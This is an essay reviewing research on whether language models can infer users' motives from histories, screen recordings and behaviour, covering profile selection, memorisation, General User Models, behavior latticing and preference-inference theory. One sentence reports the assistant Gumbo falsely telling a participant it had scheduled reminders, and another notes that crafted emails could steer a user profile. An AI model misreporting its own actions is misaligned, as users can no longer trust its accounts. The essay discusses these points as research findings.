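A user's history can improve a model's answer even if the model learns nothing about the user from it. For example, a model asked to write a headline in a particular journalist's style may learn how she writes from three of her earlier headlines. But it also learns how long a headline is and what words suit the subject, which it would learn from another journalist's headlines too.

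In *Understanding the Role of User Profile*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these effects on LaMP, a set of personalised tasks such as tagging films and writing headlines. They gave a small model one record from another user, chosen for its similarity to the current request. This helped on two of six tasks and hurt on the other four, while similar records from the user's own history helped on almost all six.

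Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, built the comparison with other users into how their system chooses records. Their "profiles" are short, ordered selections from a user's past records rather than prose. Each record pairs a situation, such as an article, with what the user did, such as the headline they wrote for it. They look for the smallest sufficient profile, meaning the smallest selection that works almost as well as the best one available.

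For each request, a search program finds up to twenty relevant records. A small model called the controller then adds one record at a time, up to ten, and can stop at any point, including before the first. To train it, the researchers tried many selections on requests for which they knew the user's real answer, and scored each selection in three ways:

- Gain is ℓ(*S*) − ℓ(∅). Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the language model gives to the user's real answer, *S* is the selection and ∅ is no profile at all.
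- Specificity compares each record with three records from other users in similar situations. If a headline raises ℓ by 0.03 and the three substitutes change it by 0.02, 0.01 and −0.01, the negative value counts as zero, the substitutes average 0.01, and the headline's specificity is 0.02. A selection earns credit for specificity only if it also beats having no profile.
- Cost is the number of tokens the selection adds to the prompt.

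After rescaling, the overall score is gain + 0.4 × specificity − 0.1 × cost. The controller learns to predict the outcome of each possible next step, so it can choose records for new requests without access to the answer.

The system beat eight other selection methods on all six LaMP tasks, though usually by only one or two points. Its profiles averaged 510 tokens, 44% fewer than those of the strongest rival. In 300 small cases checked by trying every possible selection, the controller's choice was sufficient 82% of the time and used 89 more tokens than necessary on average. More history often made answers worse. With a fixed five records, 23% of answers were worse than with no profile, and with ten records 32% were.

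Liu and colleagues then altered the finished profiles in five ways and measured how much of the gain remained.

| Profile given to the model | Answer quality (own profile = 100) | Gain over no profile | Share of gain left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own records | 100.0 | 0.041 | 100% |
| Another user's record, matched on content | 99.1 | 0.024 | 59% |
| Own situations and actions, paired wrongly | 98.7 | 0.018 | 44% |
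| Another user's record, chosen at random | 98.5 | 0.012 | 29% |
| Records with their owners' labels shuffled | 98.6 | 0.011 | 27% |
| Another user's whole profile | 98.0 | 0.005 | 12% |

The first swap is the most informative. The researchers matched records on what was known before the user acted, such as the task, subject, length and relevance to the request, and ignored what the user then did. A matched headline is therefore about as good an example of the task as the journalist's own, but it shows someone else's choice. If the model had only needed an example, the swap would not have reduced the gain. It removed 41% of the gain, so the model was using something particular to the user.

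Some of the other 59% of the gain is probably personal too, because the method replaces only one record and leaves the rest of the user's profile in place. The replacement also comes from someone who writes about the same subjects and may share the user's habits. The comparison excluded the 12.5% of records that had no good match, which may have been the most distinctive ones. Replacing the whole profile leaves only 12% of the gain, but the new profile came from an unmatched user, so the swap removed relevant examples as well as personal information.

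The effect of wrong pairings is harder to interpret. They removed more than half the gain here, whereas Wu and colleagues found that correct pairings hardly mattered except for star ratings. The two teams used different models, and the newer one may be more sensitive to which response went with which situation.

The whole effect is small. A gain of 0.041 means the model gave each token of the real answer about 4% more probability, and swapping the entire profile lowered answer quality by only 2%. The personal part of the effect may also consist of habits of style, such as a fondness for puns, which reveal little about motives. Liu and colleagues describe the result as a fact about the language model, not a causal claim about users.

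Researchers could use the same control on written profiles by predicting the bread-maker's next purchase from the profile of someone else who bought a proving basket and watched similar videos. If that profile worked just as well, then knowing that she "wants healthier food for her family" would not have improved the prediction beyond knowing that she "bakes bread".

### Memorised test data

A model can also predict a hidden action because it saw the answer in training. Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, using MovieLens-1M, a dataset of about a million film ratings by 6,040 people. They gave models a film's or user's ID number from the dataset and asked for the rest of the entry. GPT-4o gave the right title for 81% of films and the right sex, age, occupation and postcode for 17% of users. Given a user's ID number and earlier films,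 it named the next film 9% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B scored 15%, 15% and 8% on the same three tests.

Knowing a film's number does not reveal who watched it, so the figures for users and their choices matter more, but they are less certain. In *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data*, Colacicco, Guida and colleagues (2026) retested two small Llama models that had seemed to recall more than a tenth of the users. With better prompts, the models recalled up to 26% of the films but fewer than 0.1% of the users or ratings. The study did not retest the larger models.

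Memorised data can also change which system looks best. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, deliberately trained a language model on a tenth of a test dataset, mixed with six times as much unrelated data, and built seven recommenders on that model. They scored each by AUC, the probability that it ranks an item the user liked above one the user did not. On Amazon books, one recommender rose from 0.721 to 0.771 after this training, overtaking another that fell from 0.821 to 0.746. The unrelated data probably caused much of the fall.

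Memorisation could favour either profiles or histories when the two are compared. A list of forty exact titles is more likely than "enjoys complex plots" to trigger a model's recall of a particular MovieLens user, which would help the raw history. Swapping one user's records for another's does not solve the problem. LaMP's data are public, and a scientist's own paper titles might lead a model to produce her next one from memory, while a colleague's titles would not. Private histories, or ones recorded after the model's training ended, avoid this problem.

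### Opposite motives, equal predictions

A profile could greatly improve predictions in a well-controlled test and still be wrong about the user's motive. Suppose one profile of the woman on the job site describes her as afraid of losing her job, and another describes her as content and preparing to ask for a raise. Both would correctly predict that she will open more adverts tomorrow night.

Bayes' rule shows why further successes of this kind do not help. The odds of fear against contentment after an observation are the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods:

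odds after = odds before × *P*(observation if afraid) / *P*(observation if content)

If she has a 70% chance of opening adverts on a given night under either explanation, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1. Someone who starts out thinking fear is twice as likely as contentment will still think so after a hundred nights.

Testing a profile's statements directly can be easier. *From Millions of Tweets to Actionable Insights* (Rahimzadeh, Hamzehpour and colleagues, 2025) had a language model read profiles of Iranian Twitter users and answer questions about their politics, such as whether they viewed the economy positively, and compared its answers with those of people who had read the tweets. This works because people often state their opinions in tweets, whereas a reader couldn't tell from a list of job adverts whether someone feared redundancy.

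Defenders of prediction can reasonably reply that the two profiles agree only as long as her circumstances stay the same. If her company promised no more layoffs, a frightened employee might have a 10% chance of reading job adverts that night, while one collecting salary figures might still have a 70% chance. If she then opened twenty more adverts, the odds that she wants a raise rather than fears a layoff would rise sevenfold. A motive is supposed to explain behaviour across many situations, so predictions in very different situations can test it.

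Few tests so far check whether a profile interprets a person correctly. When Tan and colleagues trained BLUE on clothing and tested it on books, they wrote each new profile from the person's book reviews and used it to predict another book. This shows that the skill of writing profiles carries over from one kind of product to another. To test an interpretation of a person, they would have to write the profile from her clothing reviews, use it to predict her books, and choose cases in which rival profiles make different predictions. Even then, a correct prediction would only count against the rivals that predicted something else. For example, if a woman stops reading job adverts once her company rules out layoffs, she probably wasn't looking for a raise. But a journalist whose story about the layoffs had just collapsed would stop too, so the result wouldn't establish that the woman had feared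 losing her job.

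## Can a model infer motives by observing someone's computer use?

A job site's log shows a person only while she is looking at jobs. A recording of her whole screen would also show what she did before and after. The woman who opened forty adverts at midnight might then have sent several of them to her brother, copied the salaries into a spreadsheet, or gone back to a half-written article about layoffs. Any of these would make most other explanations for her browsing much less likely.

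Two Stanford-led teams have built systems that read recordings of people's computer use. One, General User Models, keeps a list of statements about a person, ranging from plain facts to guesses about feelings. The other, behavior latticing, is meant to explain why the person behaves as she does. Both teams tested their systems mainly by asking the people they had recorded whether the results were accurate.

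### General User Models

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that takes screenshots as the user types and clicks. One model transcribes the screen and summarises what the user did, and another turns this text into statements about the user. The program can also read emails, notifications or any other text.

Each statement comes with a confidence score. If an invitation to a friend's wedding appears on the screen, the statement that the user is invited gets a confidence of 1.0. The statement that the user needs to buy or rent a suit gets only 0.4, because nothing on the screen mentions a suit.

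The program builds its list in three steps, which the paper illustrates with its first author's fondness for ice cream.

**Propose.** The model sees the author switching between YouTube and Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers. It first explains that the author appears distracted and is typing only now and then while a recipe video plays. It then writes the statement "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", with a confidence of 6 out of 10 and a decay score of 4 out of 10, which estimates how quickly the statement will go out of date.

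**Retrieve.** Later, the model proposes another statement, that the user messaged ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The program searches its list for earlier statements with similar wording. It favours recent ones by multiplying each statement's relevance by exp(−2 × decay × age in days), where decay is a score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. After five days, a statement with a decay of 0.1 keeps 37% of its relevance, and one with a decay of 0.4 keeps only 2%. A language model then labels each result as practically the same as the new statement, similar to it, or unrelated.

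To revise, the model rereads the old and new statements with the evidence for each and combines them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes". Confidence rises to 10 and decay falls to 1. Contradictory evidence can lower the confidence instead. If confidence reaches zero, the statement stays on the list, but other programs no longer receive it by default.

The author confirms that ice cream recipes are a favourite distraction. But someone who had promised to bring dessert to an office party might have left the same two traces. The message to the colleague is good evidence of interest in ice cream but weaker evidence of distraction. The revision nevertheless raised confidence in distraction to the maximum.

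The author also gave the program exercise logs and step counts. The program inferred, with a confidence of 0.6, that the author was putting a paper deadline before exercise. This was a reasonable guess because the deadline was real, but a sprained ankle could have produced the same logs.

### Accuracy and calibration in the email study

In the first study, 18 people, most of them from one university, let the program read the last 200 emails in their main inbox. Each person then marked thirty statements as accurate or inaccurate. Ten came from the full program and ten from each of two reduced versions. One reduced version could revise statements but could not search for relevant earlier ones, so it used whichever recent statements fit in the model's input. The other could only propose statements, not revise them.

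Participants judged 76% of the full program's statements accurate, compared with 73% without retrieval and 74% without retrieval or revision. These differences were not significant. But when participants compared sets of statements directly, the full program won 62% of its comparisons, while the reduced versions won 46% and 42%.

A program can score well on accuracy by stating the obvious, as Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge. One participant marked as correct a statement that they knew investments could lose money, which is true of most adults. Another recommended the program as a replacement for zodiac signs, which appeal to people partly because of the Barnum effect, the tendency to recognise oneself in descriptions that would fit almost anyone.

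The versions differed more in calibration, which is how well their stated confidence matched how often they were right. The researchers measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence given to each statement and its truth value, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. For example, if a program gives a confidence of 0.9 to a true statement and 0.6 to a false one, the squared differences are 0.01 and 0.36, and the Brier score is 0.185.

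The full program scored 0.17, and the version without retrieval scored 0.36. The researchers suspect that related emails often arrive far apart, so a program that is given only recent statements revises them against the wrong evidence.

Shaikh and colleagues call the full program well calibrated, but its score of 0.17 is only slightly better than a program could get without being able to tell true statements from false ones. Because 76% of the statements were true, a program that gave every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.18, though it would have had to know the overall share in advance. This gap is smaller than the reported margin of error, 0.03 either way. The version without retrieval did worse than a program that always answers 0.5, which scores 0.25 regardless of which statements are true. Much of the difference between the two versions therefore comes from the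 reduced version's poor scores.

When the full program gave a statement a confidence of 10, participants always judged it accurate. Most of the program's calibration error came from giving true statements too little confidence. The instructions probably contributed to this by telling the model to be conservative and to rate how much evidence supports a statement, rather than how likely it is to be true. For example, a doctoral student probably worries about deadlines even if nothing in her inbox suggests it.

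Some statements were wrong because the inbox reflected what other people wanted from the user. One participant had received a phishing email, and the program stated with fairly high confidence that the participant was interested in its subject. Advertisements could mislead the program in the same way, and someone who knew that an assistant relied on such a profile could send the user emails designed to change it.

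### Gumbo and the screen study

In the second study, which used screenshots, five people ran the program on their own computers for five days. All were acquaintances of the researchers or of those acquaintances. They judged 79% of the sampled statements accurate. The researchers again describe the confidence scores as calibrated, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5. As before, the error came from too little confidence. For a true statement, a confidence of 0.4 gives a squared error of 0.36, while a confidence of 0.5 gives 0.25.

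Some of the statements covered by the 79% were about facts, such as a participant's employer or field of research, and participants accepted these with little hesitation. Others described a state of mind, such as one participant being unhappy with their job and another struggling to fix bugs. Participants marked these examples as correct too, but the paper does not report accuracy separately for facts and states of mind, so the program could have been right about nearly all the facts and much less often about what people felt or wanted.

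The participants were also testing Gumbo, an assistant that uses the statements to offer help before anyone asks. For each new statement, a language model thinks of five things that Gumbo could do. It estimates the probability that the user would value each suggestion (*P*), the benefit if so (*B*), the cost of disturbing the user with an unwanted suggestion (*D*), and the cost of withholding a wanted one (*W*). Gumbo makes the suggestion if interrupting has the higher expected value:

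*P* × *B* − (1 − *P*) × *D* > −*P* × *W*

This is the same as requiring *P* > *D* / (*B* + *D* + *W*). If the benefit (*B*) is 6, the harm of disturbance (*D*) is 4 and the harm of withholding (*W*) is 2, Gumbo interrupts when *P* is above one third. The model estimates all four numbers itself, so a mistaken profile can distort each of them.

The five participants rated a quarter of Gumbo's suggestions as strong or excellent, and two wanted to keep using it. Gumbo failed to carry out about a fifth of its suggestions, even though they were promising. For example, it told one participant that it had scheduled reminders when it had no way to do so.

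One of Gumbo's most successful suggestions was a plan for moving house that took into account the participant's budget, roommate and moving date. The plan depended on the participant's intention to move and their worry about it, but not on their reason for moving. Useful help often depends only on facts and intent, so the ratings of Gumbo's suggestions are weak evidence that it inferred motives.

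A filter is supposed to stop the program from recording anything the user would want to keep private. It infers what that is from the user's behaviour. For one participant, it treated sensitive topics as safe to record because the participant had read about them and discussed them with others, but people often discuss things with friends that they would not want a computer to record.

### Behavior latticing

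Zhao and colleagues argue that searching for similar statements finds only obvious connections, which they compare to a detective considering only pieces of evidence that mention the same word. Their system looks for "insights", which must be accurate and deep, meaning that they explain behaviour as well as describe it. "Amy uses Overleaf to write her paper" may be accurate, but it doesn't explain why she chose it. "Amy prefers Overleaf because it reinforces her identity as a 'serious' academic" would count as deep even if it were false.

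The system also starts with screenshots, which a model turns into a list of observations for each day. A second model groups observations that recur or seem to conflict, and writes an insight about each group. An observation can support several insights or none. Finally, the model combines the daily insights into a smaller number that cover the whole period. It records which ones recur and which apply only in certain settings, such as at work. The researchers call the result a lattice because each layer has many connections to the one below.

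One example concerns a researcher called Amy. She asked ChatGPT whether her experimental results made sense, and she pasted a section of her paper into Gemini and asked it to turn her notes into prose. She also wrote in two documents about the danger of relying too much on AI. Latticing grouped these observations as reliance on AI by someone who studies over-reliance on AI. Two other methods, which grouped the same observations by similarity of wording or concept, produced topics such as travel logistics and a naval festival called Fleet Week. The connection latticing found is more interesting, but it doesn't explain why Amy used AI this way. She may be short of time, she may be testing the tools she studies, or she may see no conflict between polishing her notes with AI and warning against over-reliance.

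The prompts encourage interpretation from the start. The paper defines observations as factual descriptions, but the prompt that produces them asks the model to bridge the gap between what users do and what they think or feel. The next prompt says that insights often grow from contradictions, and asks for at least three. A model with these instructions will probably find three tensions even in an uneventful day. Each layer draws only on the one below. If the model mistakes a pause for anxiety, the final round may combine that mistake with similar ones without rechecking the screenshots. The researchers suggest that later versions could use the insights to re-examine the observations.

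### Depth and accuracy

Nine people, all graduate students or research assistants in computer science, recorded their screens for at least four days. They then rated equal numbers of insights from latticing and statements from General User Models, 174 ratings in all, on scales from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

| Participants' rating | Latticing | General User Models | Difference |
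|---|---|---|---|
| "Reveals something important about who I am, not just what I do" | 1.17 | −0.37 | *p* < 0.001 |
| "This statement about me is accurate" | 1.30 | 1.72 | *p* = 0.08 |

The insights clearly seemed deeper to the people they described, but they most likely came with a small loss of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues say accuracy was not sacrificed, because the difference was not statistically significant. But a non-significant difference does not show that two systems are equally accurate, especially in a study of nine people. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval that runs from almost no loss of accuracy to a loss of about 0.9 points, more than half the size of the gain in depth. In an appendix, the loss is significant in a rank-based test (*p* = 0.04) but not in a model that accounts for repeated ratings by the same person (*p* = 0.09). To show that accuracy had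 not suffered, the researchers would have needed to decide beforehand how large a loss was acceptable, then recruit enough people to rule out a larger one.

The two systems' claims also differed in how easy they were to judge. General User Models inferred that one participant was applying for PhD programmes that year, which she could confirm at once. Latticing inferred that she showed "strong agency" when helping others but avoided decisions about her own career. To judge that, she had to decide what counts as avoidance and whether a few days of it are typical of her. The second claim would probably also fit many other PhD applicants.

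People's ratings of the goals a system infers about them can miss real differences between systems. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) tested Tempo, which groups a week of screenshots into actions, then activities, then long-term goals. Fourteen people rated goals from the full system, a version without the self-description they had written beforehand, and a version without the self-description or the layers of grouping. They judged 80%, 79% and 79% of the goals accurate. The scores differed more when they rated, from −3 to 3, whether each whole set reflected what mattered to them and not just what they happened to do. The averages were 0.57 for the full system, 0.79 without the self-description and 0.07 without the self-description or the layers. This supports Zhao and colleagues' view that building up in layers helps a model get beyond describing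 tasks. But Tempo also made confident mistakes, such as interpreting administrative messages sent by one of its developers as part of an effort to gain social standing in the field.

Reading an explanation can also influence how people judge it. One participant in Zhao and colleagues' second study said that an insight described something she had often discussed with her husband. This is fairly good evidence for the insight, because she already held the view before the system expressed it. Another participant said that their self-image was normally blurry and that reading the insights was like "looking at a mirror and finally understanding". Those insights may have been right, or they may have given the participant a clear story where there was none before.

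Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing their profiles of shoppers with questionnaires and interviews that did not depend on the shoppers' approval of the profiles. Another option is to test whether a model can predict what people will do. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, trained models on a month of phone use by 20 people. The models wrote down their reasoning about each user, looked up relevant earlier reasoning and predicted the user's next actions. A language model judged 17% of the predicted sequences, and 26% of the most confident ones, to be a good match for what the user did. The test is demanding because a phone user could do thousands of different things next, but like the tests that hide a user's next purchase, it cannot distinguish between motives that lead to the same action.

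### Cooking and spring break

The errors participants reported show how an accurate record can lead to a wrong interpretation. One participant had spent time cooking with friends while he had research to do. The system found a tension between the two and treated the cooking as a problem. He agreed that cooking and research competed for his time, but not that this was bad for him. The insight still made him wonder, "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?"

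The screenshots could show that he cooked when he might have worked, but not which he valued more or whether he was happy with the balance. The system seems to have relied on the common assumption that time away from work is a lapse. Its evidence comes from computer use, which captures much of people's work but little of their cooking, so other activities can easily look like interruptions. It similarly inferred that a participant in the first study turned to social media or booked personal appointments when she felt pressure at work, though she may just have remembered that she needed to book them.

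Another participant was on spring break while the system was recording. She said that several insights described who she was at that moment but did not match how she saw herself. The final layer is supposed to distinguish lasting patterns from temporary ones by comparing days, but a temporary habit can look lasting if every recorded day falls in the same holiday. Recording for longer would help here, because her term-time behaviour would differ from the holiday pattern. It would not have helped with the cook, because another month of dinners with friends would still not show whether he thought he was cooking too much.

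Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that latticing tends to overinterpret, and one participant called some of the insights "dramatized". They suggest that the system could state its uncertainty or decline to interpret some behaviour. General User Models attach a confidence score to each statement, but Zhao and colleagues describe no such score for the insights. A system could also ask the cook about his evenings before drawing a conclusion.

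### Using insights to choose how to help

An insight's accuracy may not determine whether it leads to useful help. To test whether insights improve assistance, the researchers built DAWN, an assistant that uses them to decide what to offer. Twelve other students from three North American universities recorded their screens. DAWN derived insights from the first three days of recordings and identified tasks from the last day. For each task, it picked the two most relevant insights and proposed two actions. A comparison assistant also proposed two actions, using facts about the task, such as who was working on it, but no insights.

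One student was writing a report on AI and social media. The comparison assistant offered her an outline with suggested sources. DAWN inferred that she switched between platforms and browsed social media to cope with difficult work, especially when she felt uncertain, and it offered to divide the report into very small tasks with scheduled breaks.

The students rated 140 proposed actions for 35 tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. DAWN's proposals averaged 4.60 for addressing the students' underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for the other assistant's. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.01), and remained so when the researchers accounted for several ratings from the same student. Both assistants averaged 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

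This is better evidence for the value of insights than the ratings of depth, because the students were judging offers of help rather than descriptions of themselves. But the tasks favoured DAWN. A language model had estimated how much a deep understanding of the user would change the response to each task, and the researchers kept only tasks that scored above 0.75 out of 1. The result therefore does not extend to routine tasks such as rescheduling a meeting. The ratings also cannot show whether the help would have met the students' needs in practice, because the students were rating proposals. When the assistants carried out a sample of the proposed actions, they completed 72%, and the students rated the quality of the work slightly below the middle of the scale.

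The comparison also doesn't show whether DAWN did better because it knew the individual student. Many students find it hard to start a long report, and small tasks with breaks would suit most of them, so any prompt that mentioned the strain of writing might have produced the same offer. A swapped-profile control would have helped to settle this, but neither the study by Zhao and colleagues nor the one on General User Models included one. In such a control, DAWN would receive insights about another student who was also writing a report, and the first student would rate the resulting proposals without knowing whose insights they came from. If she rated them just as highly, DAWN's advantage probably came from general knowledge of what students struggle with. If she rated them lower, DAWN was probably using something particular to her, although it could still have been wrong about why she was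 avoiding the report.

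## Can knowledge of human motives settle what behaviour leaves open?

To work out why one student is avoiding her report, an assistant has to combine general knowledge about students with what this student did. Bayes' rule gives the way to combine them:

*P*(motive | behaviour) ∝ *P*(behaviour | motive) × *P*(motive)

*P*(behaviour | motive) is the likelihood and *P*(motive) is the prior. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the motive after observing the behaviour. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Multiplying the likelihood by the prior for each motive, then dividing each product by the sum of the products, gives posteriors that add up to 1.

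### Priors and new evidence

Suppose that the woman who opened forty job adverts at midnight either wants to leave her job, is checking what other firms pay, or is putting off going to sleep. A language model gives these motives priors of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If each motive would produce the log with the same probability, say 0.1, the products are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.03. Dividing them by their total, 0.1, gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The posterior equals the prior because the log doesn't help distinguish between the motives. A model that writes "she probably wants to leave her job" is therefore only restating its prior.

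An accurate prior improves guesses on average, but it doesn't distinguish between people who behave alike. Among a thousand people with this log, guessing "wants to leave" would be right about 500 times, compared with about 333 for a random pick from the three motives. The model would make the same guess about everyone, so it would be wrong about the 200 who are checking salaries and the 300 who are staying up too late.

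Now suppose the model can also read the documents on her computer and finds a draft resignation letter. Perhaps 30% of people who want to leave would have such a draft, compared with 2% of those checking salaries and 3% of those putting off sleep. The last two columns repeat the calculation, starting from the assumption that she was probably putting off sleep.

| Motive | Prior | Likelihood of the letter | Posterior | Different prior | Posterior |
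|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to leave | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.2 | 0.73 |
| Checks salaries | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Puts off sleep | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.22 |

The two models first assigned the highest probability to different motives, but now assign it to the same one. Another piece of evidence with the same likelihoods, if independent of the letter, would bring their probabilities for that motive to 0.99 and 0.97. A second draft of the letter would not count, because most people who have written one draft will write another whatever their motive.

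The language model helps here by reading the letter, which provides new evidence that distinguishes her from the other people who opened forty adverts.

General knowledge also enters through the likelihoods. The figures 0.30, 0.02 and 0.03 are claims about what people with each motive tend to do, and one woman's records cannot confirm them. Suppose that people who put off sleep are as likely to draft resignation letters as people who want to leave, but never send them. Their likelihood would then be 0.30 too, and the probability that she wants to leave would fall from 0.92 to 0.61.

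Language models can sometimes recognise when behaviour fits several possible goals equally well. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples from block-stacking puzzles, in which a model has to work out what someone is building. After a single action that fitted every candidate goal, the model gave them all the same likelihood. In another puzzle, someone picked up block A, stacked it on S and stacked C on top, and the model correctly identified the most likely goal. But these puzzles come with a list of possible goals and clear rules about what each move achieves.

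### What complete knowledge of behaviour leaves open

A longer log may not solve the problem. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have studied the extreme case, in which the observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They call this complete pattern of behaviour a policy. From it they try to infer a reward function, which gives a number for how much the person values each action in each situation.

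Many reward functions fit the same policy, even if the observer knows exactly how the person turns wishes into choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a trivial example, which sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses it. If the woman opens another advert 70% of the time and closes her laptop 30% of the time, the rewards are about −0.36 and −1.20, which fit her behaviour perfectly because they only restate those percentages.

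*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a family of reward functions that observers cannot tell apart. For example, if someone receives a bonus whenever she enters a situation and loses the same amount when she leaves it, adjusted for the delay, the bonuses and charges cancel and she behaves as before. Some of these reward functions lead to different behaviour when circumstances change, so an experiment can rule some out, just as a promise of no more layoffs could help distinguish fear from salary research.

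The observer learns even less about someone who is still finding out what suits her. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a "no-regret" learner, roughly one whose average results approach those of the best fixed strategy over time. In general, her behaviour reveals only which action she prefers in each situation. If she reads adverts and never applies, the observer could learn that she prefers reading, but not whether applying is a close second or her last choice.

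### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

These results assume that the observer knows how the person makes decisions. But people forget things, procrastinate and misjudge their chances, so an observer has to infer their decision-making as well as their wishes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone cannot separate the two, even for an observer who can predict everything the person will do.

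A person can be described by a reward function *R*, which represents their wishes, and a planner *p*, which turns those wishes into behaviour and includes all their biases. The pair is compatible with an observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π, meaning that a person with those wishes and that planner would behave exactly as observed.

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. The proof is simply that one such planner produces π whatever the reward function is. An observer could therefore attribute any wishes to the woman on the job site and find a way of deciding that leads from those wishes to her behaviour.

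Three extreme pairs fit any behaviour:

| Pair | Reward function | Planner | What it implies about the midnight log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | She wanted to open exactly those forty adverts and apply for none |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | She hated opening every advert and always does what she hates |
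| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Produces her behaviour regardless of reward | She wants nothing and opens adverts anyway |

All three are absurd as descriptions of a person. The usual way to exclude absurd explanations is Occam's razor, which means preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. Applying a planner to its reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A program that already contains the behaviour needs only a few more lines to build any of the three extreme pairs, so they are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

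A reasonable pair, one that matches human judgements about when people are irrational, has to contain much more than the absurd ones. For example, people will pay more for something after thinking of an irrelevant high number, a bias known as anchoring. A reasonable pair would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that such a pair is probably more complex.

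This part of the argument is open to challenge. Human behaviour is very complicated, and the shortest program that reproduces it might simulate real wishes and biases. The reasonable pair would then be among the simplest. A similar argument would seem to undermine physics, because a list of events in order could always replace a law of nature, yet physicists have done well by looking for simple laws.

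Any explanation that pairs a person's wants with a planner has an opposite, in which she wants the reverse and her planner pursues the reverse of what she wants. Both explanations produce the same behaviour, and the opposite one needs a program that is barely longer. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish a smart pantry's owner who wants the Doritos from one who wants to avoid them and reliably fails.

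The observer can also misjudge beliefs. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) assume that a system acts as well as it can towards some goal, and allow both its goal and its beliefs about its surroundings to vary. They prove that every system, even a thermostat, fits at least one such description, which may be trivial, and usually several. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that she knew the opening hours will conclude that she wanted a walk.

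### Whether a language model supplies the missing assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. One example is "People do not usually do what they most hate". The observer cannot learn this from behaviour alone, because the anti-rational pair fits every observation as well as the reasonable pair does.

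In practice, people easily rule out the anti-rational pair. They judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to computers, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone.

A language model learns from what people write, so it may pick up the same assumptions. It would be very unlikely to suggest that the woman on the job site reads adverts because she hates reading them. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), citing earlier work by Jagadish and colleagues, reports that language models' priors align closely with people's.

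In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which people label a few examples for a program, such as "anchoring is a bias" or "people are at least weakly rational". The labelled examples contain little information themselves, but the program generalises from them well enough to make sense of psychology papers, Wikipedia and novels, and learns the rest from those texts.

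In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, a program fails to learn people's preferences from their writing. Writing is a kind of behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. When a politician says that he wants only to serve, a reader needs some understanding of politicians to decide whether to believe him. A program without that understanding can predict what people write about their wishes without learning which statements are true. It may form a category that matches what people mean by "preference" in the labelled examples but not elsewhere. Even in simple cases, preferences are hard to distinguish from biases. Paying more for chocolate because of an irrelevant number is a bias, and paying more because it tastes better is a preference, but Armstrong argues that the two are formally very similar.

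Language models seem to have got further than the pessimistic scenario suggests, at least in ruling out explanations that no sensible person would consider. But wanting to leave, checking salaries and putting off sleep are all sensible explanations, and people's shared assumptions don't rule out any of them.

People can also agree on an assumption that is false. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study they cite, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A model trained on mostly American writing could therefore give the same wrong explanation as most American readers for why a woman in Chennai turned down a promotion.

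Some normative assumptions are easy to mistake for observations. For example, the assumption that time away from work is a lapse seems to underlie behavior latticing's inference about the student who cooked with friends. Researchers need evidence other than the behaviour itself to test whether such assumptions are true of the people that models describe.

### Small errors in the assumed decision-maker

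Even an observer with roughly the right assumptions can reach a badly wrong conclusion. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman called Alice who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last possible day. They fed a record of her choices, one day at a time, into two programs that estimated how much she cared about finishing.

One program assumed that Alice planned rationally, apart from some random noise. A rational person who cared about the paper would write it on the first day, because waiting only leaves her slightly worse off. After Alice had waited six days, this program gave a very high probability that she did not care. The other program allowed that she might give too much weight to today's effort compared with later rewards, as procrastinators do. It never gave a high probability that she did not care.

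The first program's estimate got worse with more data until the last day. When Alice finally did the work, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the program now treated all her behaviour as noise. A program that made the same assumption would infer from forty adverts and no application that the woman does not want to change jobs.

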